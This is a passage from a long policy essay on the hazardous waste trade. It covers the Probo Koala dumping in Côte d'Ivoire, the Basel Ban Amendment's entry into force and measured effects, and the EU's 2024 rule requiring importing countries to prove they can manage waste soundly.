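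A poor state can rely on others for some of this capacity. By early July 2006 both APS and the Dutch police had samples, and APS's results could have been emailed to Abidjan, so a duty to pass on test results would have cost almost nothing. The Bamako Convention also makes checking easier by requiring a separate notification for each shipment and requiring states to limit the ports that may receive waste. A government could then put its one good laboratory where the ships arrive.

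The ability to manage waste is harder to borrow. None of the dump sites in Abidjan could treat chemical waste. allAfrica's *Toxic Waste Sites Still Not Cleaned Up, UN Rights Expert Says* reports that Ivorian officials told Ibeanu in 2008 that they lacked the technical capacity to clean up quickly. But a government that knows it has no treatment plant can refuse all chemical waste without analysing any of it. This decision is easier than the one faced by a country like India, which has some good plants and some bad ones.

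The rule that silence is not consent also protects a state whose offices barely function. Krueger describes an American environmental official who tried to follow up notices about toxic chemical shipments to Africa and found that the responsible offices either did not have the notice or could not understand it well enough to act. The greater danger is that an office will sign a form without being able to judge what it describes.

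Greenpeace's records, which Krueger analyses, give a rough idea of how often governments refused hazardous waste. Between 1970 and 1990 developing countries rejected 78 of 103 known proposals. Between 1989 and 1993 importing states outside the OECD rejected only 135 of 667. The two figures cover different groups of countries, and Krueger thinks the fall may reflect the growing number of proposals for recycling, which importers had more reason to accept. The earlier figure suggests that poor governments could often refuse waste when they knew about it, but neither figure shows whether they understood the shipments they accepted.

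The capacity objection is therefore a good reason to disregard a signature when no independent party has tested the waste or inspected the plant. It is a weaker reason for a permanent ban, because a state can acquire a laboratory and a plant. It also does not explain why an official who knows the plant is inadequate might sign anyway.

### The licence and the single signature

Tommy received its licence on 12 July 2006, a week after the waste went back on board in Amsterdam. The African Court describes Tommy as a company set up solely to dispose of the *Probo Koala*'s waste for Trafigura. That description is hard to reconcile with Amnesty International and Greenpeace Netherlands' chronology, in which attempts to use Nigeria continued until 16 August and Tommy first appears on 18 August. Someone may have prepared Abidjan as a fallback, but the Court gives no evidence of this.

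Côte d'Ivoire's national commission of inquiry reported on 21 November 2006 and faulted officials for licensing a firm that could not treat chemical waste. Five days later the president reinstated three officials who had been suspended since September. Prosecutors had charged port and customs officials, but in October 2008 a criminal court acquitted the state's officials. It sentenced Tommy's head to 20 years in prison and an employee of the shipping agent to five. (The African Court wrongly calls these two men Trafigura officials in parts of its judgment.)

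None of this proves bribery. An official may license an unfit firm through carelessness or as a favour to a friend. The reinstatements and acquittals are compatible with a cover-up, but also with incompetent officials who had committed no crime. The case is better evidence that a licence can be worthless than that someone paid a bribe for it.

The waste trader Gianfranco Ambrosini boasted that he could easily get one official's signature. His boast points to a weakness in the consent procedure, though it is not evidence about any particular official. If a trader needs written approval from a single office, the person in charge of that office can sell that approval. Taking the waste to Abidjan instead of treating it in the Netherlands saved roughly €300,000 to €500,000 before the cost of the voyage. A trader could have offered an official many years' salary out of that and still saved money.

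The usual remedy for a bribed agent is to cancel the deal. If a buyer bribes an estate agent to sell a house cheaply, the owner can normally undo the sale, even though the agent had authority to sign, because the buyer can give the house back. A bribe to accept waste may come to light years after the drums have leaked, or never. Krueger concludes that notification is useless if the authority is colluding with the trader.

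A flat ban leaves a corrupt official with nothing to approve, but it also blocks honest approvals. Suppose nine honest approvals each leave a country $20,000 better off, and a tenth, bought with a bribe, does $300,000 of damage. The country would do better to refuse all ten. If the bribed approval did only $100,000 of damage, the country would do better to keep the consent procedure and try to catch bribes. The corruption objection is therefore strongest for very dangerous waste that brings the country little benefit. Requiring a second signature from an independent agency, or publishing each notification before anyone approves it, would make bribery harder.

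An export ban does not remove every opportunity for bribery. A trader can still pay a customs officer to overlook a false label, as happened at Koko.

### When rulers may dispose of what belongs to their people

A government can also serve itself without anyone taking a bribe. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), the philosopher Thomas Pogge criticised what he called the international resource privilege, under which whoever controls a country, even by force, can sell its oil or minerals and other states will treat the buyer as the rightful owner. Pogge compared such rulers to a gang that overpowers a warehouse's guards and sells the goods, except that the gang's customers do not become the owners. He added that the privilege gives people a reason to seize power.

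Leif Wenar, another philosopher, developed the point in "Property Rights and the Resource Curse" (2008). He argued that a country's resources belong to its people, so a government may sell them only if the people could have authorised the sale. At a minimum, they must be able to find out about it and oppose it without risking serious harm. Wenar wanted rich countries to stop their own firms from buying resources where people cannot do this.

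Both were writing mainly about oil and minerals, but the argument seems at least as strong for waste. A ruler who sells oil without authority takes wealth from his people, and one who sells space for toxic waste also endangers their health, which was never his property or the state's. Wenar's remedy also resembles the Ban Amendment, because under both, rich states restrain their own companies rather than wait for the foreign ruler to change.

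But his test would produce a different list of countries. Ghana has competitive elections and a free press, so its people can oppose a waste contract, but Germany is not allowed to send it hazardous waste. Turkey is in Annex VII as an OECD member, although Freedom House, an American group that rates political rights, has classed it as "not free" since 2018. Someone who objects to the consent of unaccountable rulers should want a rule based on how countries are governed. Such a rule would be much harder to agree on than a list of OECD members, since governments would have to judge one another's legitimacy.

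Pogge's argument also needs a limit. If nothing an unelected government signs can bind its people, then its contracts for vaccines or food can't bind them either. The argument should probably apply only to deals that expose people to serious harm they cannot avoid or reverse. Most purchases of vaccines and food would then still be binding, but deals to accept untreated chemical waste would not.

Côte d'Ivoire's government had a weak claim to speak for its people in 2006. The president's term had ended the previous October, and the next presidential election was not held until 2010. The 2007 settlement fits Pogge's and Wenar's argument better than the unloading does. The government accepted Trafigura's money and in return gave up the power to prosecute people the victims wanted to see in court. The African Court ruled that the agreement had no effect against the victims, because there was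 no evidence that they had taken part in the negotiations. In FIDH's *Victory at the African Court*, the president of one of the groups that brought the case said she hoped companies and governments would stop signing such agreements.

The Court held the state mainly responsible, although it accepted that the violations had begun with Trafigura. It ordered the government to put Trafigura's money into a compensation fund within a year, reopen the criminal investigation, and post environment officials in every port and empower them to monitor waste coming off ships. In August 2024, nearly a year after the judgment, Amnesty International wrote that no criminal court had held a state official accountable for the dumping.

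## Entry into force in 2019 and the effect on the waste trade

The Parties adopted the Ban Amendment in 1995, but it did not take effect until December 2019, because they disagreed for years about how many ratifications it needed and states were slow to ratify. It was therefore not in force in 2006, when Dutch officials let the *Probo Koala* leave Amsterdam, although European law already prohibited sending the ship's waste to Africa.

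### How to count three-fourths

Under Article 17(5) of the Convention, quoted in the Basel Convention's *Amendments*, an amendment takes effect 90 days after ratification "by at least three-fourths of the Parties who accepted them". If "accepted" means "ratified", the test is circular, because every Party that has ratified an amendment has accepted it. The phrase therefore had to refer to another group, and the Parties considered two possibilities.

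The fixed-time reading limits the group to states that were Parties when the meeting adopted the amendment, while the current-time reading includes all Parties on the day of the count. The table applies both readings. Its column of all ratifications includes the European Union's, which does not count towards the fixed-time threshold.

| Date | Parties to the Convention | All ratifications of the ban | Needed, current-time | Ratifications by Parties of 1995 | Needed, fixed-time |
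|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 159 | 44 | 120 | 33 | 66 |
| October 2011 | 178 | 71 | 134 | 49 | 66 |
| September 2019 | 187 | 97 | 141 | 66 | 66 |
| April 2026 | 191 | 104 | 144 | 69 | 66 |

On the current-time reading, which requires ratification by three-fourths of the Convention's current Parties, the 97 ratifications of September 2019 would have been 44 too few, and the ban would still not be in force today. The threshold rises as states join the Convention. For every four new Parties, three more ratifications are needed to keep the gap from growing.

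The fixed-time approach required 66 ratifications, three-fourths of 87 Parties rounded up, as the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019) confirms. Basel Action Network's *Ban Ratification Deposit Box* lists the 87 by name, and by the official ratification dates, Croatia was the 66th of them to ratify. Sources disagree on the number, however. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *10th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP10)* (2011) gives 62, which would fit 82 Parties, and other accounts give 63. Basel Action Network counts 90 Parties in one passage of its country table, which would require 68 ratifications, and 87 in another. Miscounting is easy because the Convention binds a new member only 90 days after it joins. Qatar, for example, had joined six weeks before the vote and was not yet a Party.

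### The compromise of 2011

In 2004 the Secretariat asked the UN's Office of Legal Affairs which reading was right. The office's replies, published in extracts by the Basel Convention, favoured the current-time reading. When a treaty does not specify a method or is ambiguous, the UN Secretary-General, who receives the ratifications, counts the Parties at the time each ratification arrives. The office found nothing in the article or its negotiating records that called for a different method. In February 2007 it added that this practice was a fallback and the Secretary-General would follow any interpretation the Parties formally agreed on.

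The Parties failed at several meetings to agree on how to count the ratifications the amendment needed to enter into force. The president of the 2008 meeting in Bali asked governments to find a way forward, and Indonesia and Switzerland offered to lead informal talks. Their proposal went to the next meeting, in Cartagena, Colombia, in October 2011. The European Union, Colombia, Egypt and Iraq supported the fixed-time reading, which counted only ratifications by states that were Parties when the amendment was adopted in 1995. Japan and India asked for more discussion.

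The Parties adopted the fixed-time reading in decision BC-10/3, as part of a package that also covered illegal traffic, guidelines for sound management, and help for countries that wanted to prohibit imports. Japan, Australia and New Zealand said they would have preferred the current-time reading. They lost little by giving way, because under either reading the ban binds only the Parties that accept it. The decision, in the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of the Ban Amendment*, states that the interpretation "does not compel any party to ratify". It also lists strict use of the consent procedure as another responsible way to deal with waste that poor countries cannot manage. The Parties therefore made it easier for the ban to enter into force without agreeing that the consent procedure had failed.

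The legal dispute probably delayed the ban less than one might expect. Even under the fixed-time reading, the more generous one, the ban needed ratification by 66 of the states that were Parties in 1995, and the 66th ratified only in September 2019. Accepting that reading from the start would not have brought the ban into force any earlier, unless the uncertainty had discouraged states from ratifying. There is little sign that it did, since ratifications by the 1995 Parties slowed after the compromise, from about three a year (49 in the sixteen years before it) to about two a year (17 in the eight years after it).

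Sixteen of the last 17 ratifications that brought the ban into force came from states outside Annex VII, including Guatemala, Malawi and Iran. The ban binds rich exporters but imposes no duty on these states. In spring 2019 the Parties noted in a Basel Convention decision that only two more ratifications were needed. St Kitts and Nevis ratified on 29 August and Croatia, which had come under Annex VII when it joined the EU, on 6 September. The ban took effect 90 days later, on 5 December.

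### The states that the ban now binds

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* listed 104 parties to the amendment in May 2026, the same total as in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle*. Seven states have ratified it since Croatia did: Costa Rica in 2019, Sierra Leone in 2020, Nicaragua in 2021, Mexico in 2022, Brazil and Thailand in 2023, and the Dominican Republic in 2024. Older pages are therefore out of date, including Agence Europe's *ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries*, which lists Brazil and Mexico among the states that have not joined.

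Mexico's ratification restricts its own exports, because Mexico belongs to the OECD. Colombia and Costa Rica ratified as importers and joined the OECD afterwards, so the natural reading of Annex VII now bars them from exporting hazardous waste to neighbours outside the annex. Seven Annex VII states are not bound by the ban: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States.

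The ban's entry into force changed little for most exporters. EU law had prohibited the exports it covers from every member state since 1998. Several years before 2019, Basel Action Network counted 35 of the 41 states then in Annex VII as having ratified the ban or put it into national law. Comparing the waste trade in 2018 and 2020 would therefore show very little about the ban's effect, because the main exporters that were free to ship in 2018 had not ratified it and were still free to ship in 2020.

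### What people expected

Campaigners called the 1994 decision a historic victory and have credited it with a sharp fall in waste exports to poor countries. This cannot be confirmed from Greenpeace's yearly counts, which end in 1993. The counts had also already fallen by half that year, before the Parties adopted any ban.

Montgomery (1994), in *Banning Waste Exports*, predicted that the decision would change almost nothing. Less than 0.5% of industrialised countries' hazardous waste crossed a border, and at least 80 to 90% of that went to another OECD country. He cites an estimate that OECD countries exported about 1.2 million tons a year in the 1980s. If 10 to 20% of this left the OECD, the ban could stop a legal trade of 120,000 to 240,000 tons a year. Guinea-Bissau's contract alone would have brought in three million tonnes a year, so the proposals that made headlines were far larger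 than the actual trade. Montgomery warned that all such figures were unreliable, and the researcher who compiled the export estimate suspected that more than half the exports went outside the OECD.

Montgomery also pointed out that the worst cases were already illegal. In 1991, for example, importers in Bangladesh bought fertiliser that an American firm had mixed with dust from a copper smelter. A second rule against the shipment will not stop a seller who is prepared to deceive his customer. Montgomery feared that poor countries would neglect their own controls if they thought exporters were responsible for keeping waste out. Malaysia is a counterexample, since it ratified the ban and later prohibited electronic waste imports itself.

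His figures suggest that the ban could not have reduced the tonnage of world trade by much. It might still prevent serious harm, because even a small cargo can do great damage, as the *Probo Koala*'s did.

### A before-and-after test

The economists Kellenberg and Levinson tested the effect in *Waste of Effort?* (2013; journal version 2014), using United Nations trade data on 124 countries from 1988 to 2008. They added up the tonnage that each country sent to each other country every year under the 60 customs codes whose main description is waste, scrap, slag, residue or ash. The resulting 46,149 yearly flows totalled about 2.2 billion tons, of which 1.3 billion moved between Annex VII states and 456 million went from Annex VII states to the rest of the world.

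After an Annex VII state ratified the ban, the average yearly shipment from that state to a country outside the annex doubled, from about 17,000 to 34,000 tons. But the whole waste trade grew from 45 million tons in 1992 to 221 million in 2008, so the average would probably have risen even if the ban had kept these shipments lower than they would otherwise have been.

Kellenberg and Levinson dealt with this by comparing changes in shipments. In a hypothetical example, Denmark sends 100 tonnes of waste a year to Sweden and 50 to Kenya before it ratifies. Afterwards it sends 200 to Sweden. If the ban made no difference, one would expect shipments to Kenya to double too, to 100. If Kenya receives only 75, the estimated effect is a fall of 25%, even though shipments to Kenya grew. Their statistical model makes this comparison for all the countries at once and allows for the usual influences on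 trade, such as distance and the size of each economy.

The table shows the estimated change in shipments from Annex VII states to other countries when the exporter ratified the ban, with coefficients converted to percentages. The last column uses only the 20 codes that best match the Convention's list of hazardous wastes, such as lead ash, clinical waste and used batteries.

| What the model allows for | All 60 codes | 20 most hazardous codes |
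|---|---|---|
| Year, distance, size of economy and similar factors | −33% | −59% |
| Everything particular to each country in each year | −33% | −35% |
| Also everything lasting about each pair of countries | +2% | −12% |

The effect almost disappears in the third row, which compares each pair of countries with itself before and after ratification. Neither figure in that row differs from zero by more than chance could explain. The effect looks large in the first two rows, but they partly compare states that ratified with states that did not, and the ratifiers may already have been sending less waste to poor countries. Kellenberg and Levinson conclude that the Annex VII states that ratified were confirming a pattern of trade they already had.

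They also checked whether ratifying states were evading the ban by sending waste through rich countries that had not ratified. If so, those rich countries should have sent a larger share of their waste to poor countries when more of their imports came from ratifiers. The economists found no such pattern.

The results for the Convention itself also show no clear reduction in trade. Once both countries had joined, shipments between them showed no clear change for the 60 codes and were 48% higher for the 20 hazardous codes. The likely reason for the increase is that the Convention normally forbids members to trade hazardous waste with non-members, so when the second country joins, trade between the two becomes lawful again under the consent procedure.

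### The one clear reduction

Kellenberg and Levinson did find one reduction. When a country outside Annex VII ratified the ban, its imports of the 20 hazardous types of waste from Annex VII states fell by an estimated 44%. The usual margin of error is wide, from a fall of about 12% to about 67%.

Since the ban imposes no duties on importers, these governments probably tightened their own import rules around the same time, or began to enforce rules they already had. Kellenberg and Levinson link the result to an economic argument that a small country unable to enforce its environmental laws may do best to refuse waste imports altogether. They add that such a country does not obviously need a treaty to do so.

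The estimate, like Malaysia's ban on electronic waste, suggests that poorer importers can protect themselves by refusing waste. But it is one clear result among many estimates, and the effect does not appear in the data for all 60 codes. It also covers only governments that cared enough to ratify the amendment.

### How much the null result proves

The finding that exporters' ratification made no difference is uncertain. For the hazardous codes, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 33% to a rise of about 17%, so the ban could have cut those shipments by a quarter without the study detecting it. The range for all 60 codes is narrower, from a fall of about 13% to a rise of about 20%, but these codes include cotton waste, scrap paper and clean scrap metal, most of which the ban does not cover. The average flow from an Annex VII state to a country outside the annex was about 45,000 tons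 a year for all the codes and 2,500 for the hazardous ones, so a large fall in hazardous shipments could easily go undetected in the total.

The model also treats an exporter as restricted from the year it ratified, but EU law restricted every member state from 1998. Germany ratified in 2002 and France in 2003. Italy, Ireland and Greece ratified after the data end, so the study counts them as unrestricted throughout. For France, the before-and-after comparison is mostly between two periods in which the same prohibition applied. If the EU's rule had sharply reduced exports in 1998, this method would have missed much of the effect.

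Kellenberg and Levinson also had to leave out every pair of countries in any year when no waste moved between them, because their model uses the logarithm of the tonnage and zero has no logarithm. But a ban is supposed to stop trade altogether. If Denmark had sent hazardous waste to Kenya every year until Denmark ratified the amendment and then stopped, the years after ratification would be missing from the data.

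Despite these weaknesses, the study gives good grounds for rejecting claims that the waste trade as a whole collapsed. A dramatic collapse in recorded trade would probably have appeared somewhere in the estimates, and none did. The study cannot establish whether the ban moderately reduced the hazardous part of the trade.

### Studies with later data

Deltas and Thakur (2023), in *Trade Clubs and International Environmental Agreements*, used about another decade of trade data and a method that keeps observations of zero trade. They studied membership of the Convention, not ratification of the ban. They treated the Convention as a club, because members may not normally trade hazardous waste with non-members, and examined how the effect of joining depends on the club's size.

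A country that joins the Basel Convention when half the world belongs loses an estimated 62% of its waste trade with non-members and 23% of its trade with members. By the same estimates, a country that joins when 90% belongs still loses about half its trade with non-members, but its trade with members nearly triples. Almost every country now belongs, so the consent procedure seems to be more a condition for entering the market than a barrier to trade. Critics of the 1989 rules had predicted that a consent procedure would make the waste trade respectable without reducing it. The estimates fit that prediction, but they cannot show whether the additional waste went to plants that could handle it.

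In the newest study, *Not All Waste Trades Alike*, Bolatto, Santi and Tremuli (2026) examined trade in plastic, paper, glass, steel and aluminium from 2001 to 2022, but they did not test the ban either. They found that, for plastic and aluminium, technical requirements such as testing and certification were associated with more trade in waste relative to ordinary products of the same material. They suggest that certification reassures buyers who cannot inspect a bale of scrap before paying for it. This supports the idea of using independent checks to make consent more trustworthy, at least for materials that people want to buy.

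Research has also examined National Sword, the import restrictions China imposed through its own law. The restrictions redirected much of the world's waste trade and increased flows within the OECD. As with the 44% estimate, the importer's refusal had a visible effect, but few importers are large enough to change the whole market.

The clearest shift in recent figures followed a different change to the Convention, which since 2021 has required the importing country's consent for most mixed plastic waste. *Shift to intra-EU-OECD trade enhanced environmental benefits* compares plastic waste trade among 21 countries in the two years before and after the change. The share moving among the EU and OECD countries in the sample rose by 12 percentage points, to 71%. A consent rule may therefore have moved trade away from poorer countries without a worldwide ban, but the comparison cannot separate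 its effect from those of other events. The EU began to prohibit exports of hard-to-recycle plastic to countries outside the OECD in the month the consent rule took effect, several Asian governments were tightening their own rules, and the pandemic disrupted shipping in both periods.

### Shipments that the records miss

All these studies depend on what traders declare to customs. Bolatto and colleagues point out that customs statistics cover goods with a positive price, which buyers want for the material in them. Waste that its owner pays someone to take away mostly does not appear. Guinea-Bissau's contract was for waste of this kind, so even a complete end to such dumping might barely change the figures. These data are therefore least useful for testing the ban on exports for final disposal, which was the least controversial part of the amendment.

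The Convention has its own statistics because Parties must report their imports and exports of hazardous waste. But states report only after they join, so there is no earlier period to compare, and many never submit their reports. The Secretariat told the 2011 meeting that reporting had declined in recent years. Kellenberg and Levinson compared their customs data with the available official reports and found only a moderate correlation of 0.51 for all 60 codes (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.37 for the 20 codes they had chosen as closest to the Convention's definition of hazardous waste.

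Mislabelling can make a ban look more successful than it is. For example, a country might receive 1,000 tonnes of declared battery scrap a year before a ban. If it then received 300 tonnes under that name from exporters that had not ratified, and 700 tonnes in containers marked as second-hand goods, without notification to any authority, recorded imports would fall by 70% while the same amount of lead reached the same smelters. Japan warned the 2011 meeting that the ban might increase illegal traffic in this way. Nobody has measured whether it did, and a rise in seizures would not prove it, because customs officers also find more illegal waste when they open more containers.

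## The European Union's 2024 rule: a request plus proof of capacity

The Ban Amendment applies regardless of what an importing government wants or how good its plants are. Under *Regulation (EU) 2024/1157* (2024), both will matter for some of the waste that the amendment leaves out, such as scrap metal and paper. From 21 May 2027, EU firms may send such waste to a country outside the OECD only if that country's government has asked for it and shown that the country can manage it soundly.

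The rule is a middle course between relying on the importing country's consent and ignoring it. Denmark, however, still asked for a total export ban in its 2022 comments to the Council of the EU.

The rule affects much more waste than the Ban Amendment does. The EU exported 32 million tonnes of waste in 2025, about 40% of it to countries outside the OECD, according to eNCA's *Who gets Europe's scrap?* (2026). That 40% is nearly 13 million tonnes, more than fifty times Montgomery's upper estimate of the yearly trade that the 1994 ban could stop. Over half of the waste exported in 2022 was iron and steel scrap, according to Down To Earth's *EU's new rules on waste shipments entail recycling challenges for Indian industries*.

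### What a country can apply for

No government can apply to import hazardous waste from the EU. The European Parliament's *Shipments of waste* confirms that the EU has kept its bans on exporting such waste for recovery outside the OECD and on exporting waste for final disposal. The EU's ban covers more than the treaty requires, including household waste, the residue from burning it, and waste with too high a concentration of persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down very slowly). It also covers non-hazardous circuit boards, which the treaty would let a German firm send to Ghana with Ghana's written consent.

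The table shows the rules for waste that a European firm exports for recovery.

| Type of waste | To a country outside the OECD | To an OECD country |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | Banned | Allowed with consent |
| Plastic | Banned since 21 November 2026; governments may apply from 21 May 2029 | Allowed with consent, unless the EU restricts it |
| Most other non-hazardous waste | From 21 May 2027, allowed only if the EU has approved the country for that waste | Allowed, unless the EU suspends it |

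### How a country applies

Under the EU's previous rule, the European Commission sent every non-OECD country a questionnaire. A government could prohibit a type of non-hazardous waste, require notification and consent, or let the waste in with only basic paperwork, as Dublin City Council's *Waste Shipments from Ireland to Non-OECD Countries* explains. If a government did not reply, notification and consent were required. Under the new rule, a government that does not apply to receive waste from the EU will get none.

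According to EU Reporter's *EU waste legislation*, a government applies by submitting a form and detailed evidence, in English or with an English translation. It names each type of waste it wants to import. The Commission checks whether the country can manage that waste soundly and complies with international conventions on workers' rights, and may ask for more information. The Commission then approves or rejects the country for each type of waste separately.

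From May 2027, before shipping waste to an approved country, a European exporter must also ensure that an independent auditor has checked the plant that will receive it. A public authority must have authorised or accredited the auditor. The exporter may not use a plant that fails. The Commission will keep a register of audited plants, but exporters cannot rely on a listing as proof that a plant is sound.

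The importing government's consent is less specific than under the Basel procedure, because its application covers a type of waste for years ahead rather than a single load. In 2022, member states discussed wording that would have let a government ask in its application to approve shipments case by case.

The Commission must update the list of approved countries at least every two years. It can remove a country that no longer meets the conditions, after giving its government a chance to answer the evidence.

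### Who pays for the proof

The applicant government has to collect the data and write the file, while the exporter has to arrange the audit. European authorities may also charge the exporter for inspections and paperwork. The exporter can recover some of these costs by charging the foreign recycler more for the scrap.

The cost of an application matters most to countries that import little waste. Suppose an application costs €500,000 to prepare. India imported 3.5 million tonnes of European waste in 2022, so it would pay about 14 cents for each tonne of that year's imports. A country that imported 2,000 tonnes would pay €250 a tonne, probably more than its recyclers could earn from the material.

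EU Reporter's *Commission receives first requests from non-OECD countries* counted 24 applications in the first round, which closed on 21 February 2025. Nearly 150 countries had not applied. The Commission then accepted late applications, which brought the total to 32. Some of the other governments presumably did not want European waste, and some may have been unable to compile the evidence. The rule excludes both groups, so it may stop some trade that would have been safe.

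### The draft list of September 2026

The European Commission published its draft list on 18 September 2026 and invited comments until 16 October (*Commission publishes draft list of countries authorised to import EU waste*, 2026). The final list was due by 21 November, but the Commission put it off until the end of the year.

Haas (2026), in *European Commission proposes India, Pakistan scrap export ban*, reports that India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Egypt and Saudi Arabia are on the draft list for some types of waste, but not for iron and steel scrap. The omission of scrap explains why Residuos Profesional's *BIR advierte de que el cierre de mercados internacionales de residuos* (2026) describes India as excluded, along with Malaysia and Thailand. Eco-Business' *EU scrap rules threaten aluminium supply to Southeast Asian recyclers* also reports that Malaysia and Thailand may lose direct access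 to European scrap metal.

The Commission found that Bangladesh had some basic controls but did not fully cover landfill safeguards, checks on sites or record-keeping. Pakistan met several requirements but had not shown, among other things, that its recyclers prevented emissions while preparing scrap for the furnace. Egypt lacked the data to say what proportion of its metal waste it recycled.

Most of these are failures to prove something. Egypt's missing figure does not show that Egyptian steelworks pollute, since a country with good plants and poor statistics could fail in the same way. The figure is still relevant, because a ministry that does not know how much scrap its industry recycles is unlikely to know what happens to the rest.

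### India's application

India was the second-largest destination for the EU's waste in 2022, after Turkey. In January 2025, the president of the Bureau of International Recycling, the global recyclers' federation, warned that India had to apply by 21 February, S&P Global reported. India would have to name each material it wanted and show that it treated that material responsibly.

By June 2026 India was asking the EU to reconsider, because less scrap would raise costs for Indian steel and aluminium producers. Free Press Journal's *India Seeks EU Relief From Planned Scrap Export Curbs* reports that India wanted either continued access or quotas. Quotas fit badly with a test of capacity, though they are a normal compromise in trade disputes. A quota would limit the scrap for no reason if Indian plants can handle it, and would only reduce the damage if they cannot.

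The Commission's draft rejected India as a destination for iron and steel scrap because of gaps in its rules on pollution and efficiency. Haas quotes the draft's finding that India had "no comprehensive" rules for reducing emissions of heavy metals, dust and several toxic compounds, and no detailed requirements for treating wastewater. India also had no rules requiring energy efficiency plans, records of energy use, or a steady flow of scrap into shredders.

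The pollution findings concern the kind of harm that Indian scientists measured around the Thane lead smelter in the 1990s. The efficiency findings are much less relevant to whether a plant is safe for its neighbours. A steelworks that wastes electricity adds to carbon emissions, but its owner bears much of the cost. India would probably have failed on pollution alone, but the other requirements make it easier for Indian recyclers to say that the test is about something besides safety.

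The Commission assessed India's rules, not its individual steelworks. If the draft becomes final, an Indian plant with filters as good as any in Germany will lose access to European scrap, even if it would pass an audit. A country with good rules on paper can also have dangerous plants. The Thane smelter, for example, operated despite a legal limit for lead in the air. Audits are meant to catch such plants, but auditors visit only occasionally. Between visits, the neighbours depend on Indian inspectors and Indian law, which is a reason to assess the country as well as the plant.

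India can apply again when the Commission updates the list. BIR thought the first round gave governments too little time to respond. Szombathy (2026), in *BIR urges EU to reconsider recycled metal export restrictions*, reports that BIR asked for four more weeks so that ministries, regulators and plants could prepare their evidence together. A government that applied by the first deadline waited almost 19 months for the draft and then had four weeks to answer it. The complaint seems fair, especially since so many of the findings concern missing evidence.

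### The plastic ban and Turkey

The EU stopped exporting plastic waste to all countries outside the OECD on 21 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU bans plastic waste exports to non-OECD countries* (2026), the ban will last until at least 21 May 2029, when governments may start applying for exemptions. Until then, the ban works much like the Ban Amendment.

The Commission argues first that plastic exports to these countries are likely to cause serious environmental problems there. According to the regulation's preamble, their standards and infrastructure are "in most cases" less developed than the EU's. This supports testing each country more than it supports making all of them wait two and a half years. The Commission's second reason, that the EU should take more responsibility for its own waste, does not depend on how well other countries recycle. It is close to Basel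 Action Network's argument that countries should deal with their waste at home.

About half of the 1.4 million tonnes of plastic waste that the EU exported in 2025 went outside the OECD, mostly to Malaysia, Indonesia and Vietnam. That is some 700,000 tonnes, less than 2% of the roughly 40 million tonnes of plastic waste the EU produces each year. Keeping it in Europe looks feasible, but exporters may instead send it to Turkey, an OECD member that already took 510,000 tonnes in 2025. If half of the 700,000 tonnes went there, Turkey's imports from the EU would rise by more than two-thirds.

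India, which is not an OECD member, must prove its capacity before it can receive scrap, whereas exports to Turkey, which is a member, continue unless the Commission finds too little evidence that Turkey manages the waste soundly. The Commission must then discuss the problem with the Turkish government, and may suspend exports only if the answers are inadequate. The European Union justifies the difference by saying that OECD countries generally have higher standards. Like the Ban Amendment, it uses OECD membership as a rough guide to those standards.

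The Commission published an assessment of Turkey's plastic recycling on the same day as the draft list, in which it acknowledged that Turkey had strengthened its legislation and reported outside groups' concerns about how Turkey manages plastic waste. Two months later, the Commission still described exports to OECD countries as possible, though under greater scrutiny.

The EU's rule nevertheless improves on Annex VII in its treatment of OECD members. It lets evidence about a particular member count against that member, and it requires audits of plants in OECD countries too.

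### The exporter as judge

For non-hazardous waste, the EU's rule nearly grants what Indian recyclers asked for in 1997, the right to import whatever they could process soundly. But European officials decide whether India meets that condition, and Indian voters have no say in how strict it is.

The officials also work for governments with an interest in the result. European steelmakers want the scrap because melting it produces less carbon than making steel from ore. ArcelorMittal, one of the largest, told the news agency AFP that recycled metal was a "strategic resource". The steelmakers' trade association, Eurofer, cites the Commission's findings against India as a reason to be strict. The regulation's preamble mentions reducing the EU's dependence on others for raw materials as a benefit of keeping waste in the EU.

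None of this proves that the Commission assessed India unfairly. Europe's recyclers want to keep exporting and have lobbied against the restrictions. Their representative, Emmanuel Katrakis, told AFP that about 80% of recycled steel and aluminium already stays in Europe, and that "you don't create demand by closing borders". Several countries failed on metal, while the Philippines received a favourable assessment for paper. An effort to protect steelmakers would be expected to produce these results, but an impartial test could have produced them too, because melting scrap metal produces more dangerous emissions than pulping paper.

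More worryingly, eNCA reported in November that a Commission source said the Commission was trying to bridge the views of recyclers and manufacturers. Whether India limits heavy-metal emissions from its furnaces is a factual question, and the answer doesn't depend on either European industry's need for scrap.

The EU can reply that it regulates only its own exports. It does not order India to change its laws, and India may still buy scrap from Japan or the United States. A seller may refuse to supply a buyer he thinks will handle the goods dangerously, and the Basel Convention already requires exporting states to do this for hazardous waste. This argument addresses the claim that the EU is violating Indian sovereignty but not the complaint about bias, because the EU could have every right to decide and still decide for the wrong reasons. It could better answer that complaint by having experts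 from outside the EU review its decisions, or by publishing what a rejected country must change and approving the country once it has made those changes.

### The rule and the three objections

The EU's rule deals most directly with the capacity objection. An independent auditor has to visit the plant, and the Commission has to assess whether the country's laws and inspectors can keep the plant safe afterwards. But an audit cannot show that every later load reaches the plant.

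European standards also do little about waste from elsewhere. Miranda (2026), in *The EU’s Changing Waste Export Rules and the Philippines*, asks how much stricter export rules can protect an importing country whose own enforcement is uneven. The Philippines has had a law on hazardous waste since 1990, yet 103 containers of Canadian waste arrived in Manila in 2013 and 2014. In April 2025, a Manila court's ruling on the separate customs status of Subic Bay, a free port, affected enforcement against private importers of electronic waste, and environmental groups have challenged the ruling. Basel Action Network has flagged more than 234 containers of suspected electronic and plastic waste from the United States since March 2025, though Miranda cautions that some may not contain illegal waste.

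The plastic ban will probably change little for the Philippines, which was not among the EU's main destinations in 2025. The country received a favourable assessment for paper, but it may still have serious weaknesses in how it controls other waste. The EU's rule helps Filipino customs officers mainly because it may reduce the number of European containers they have to check, and it does not affect containers from the United States.

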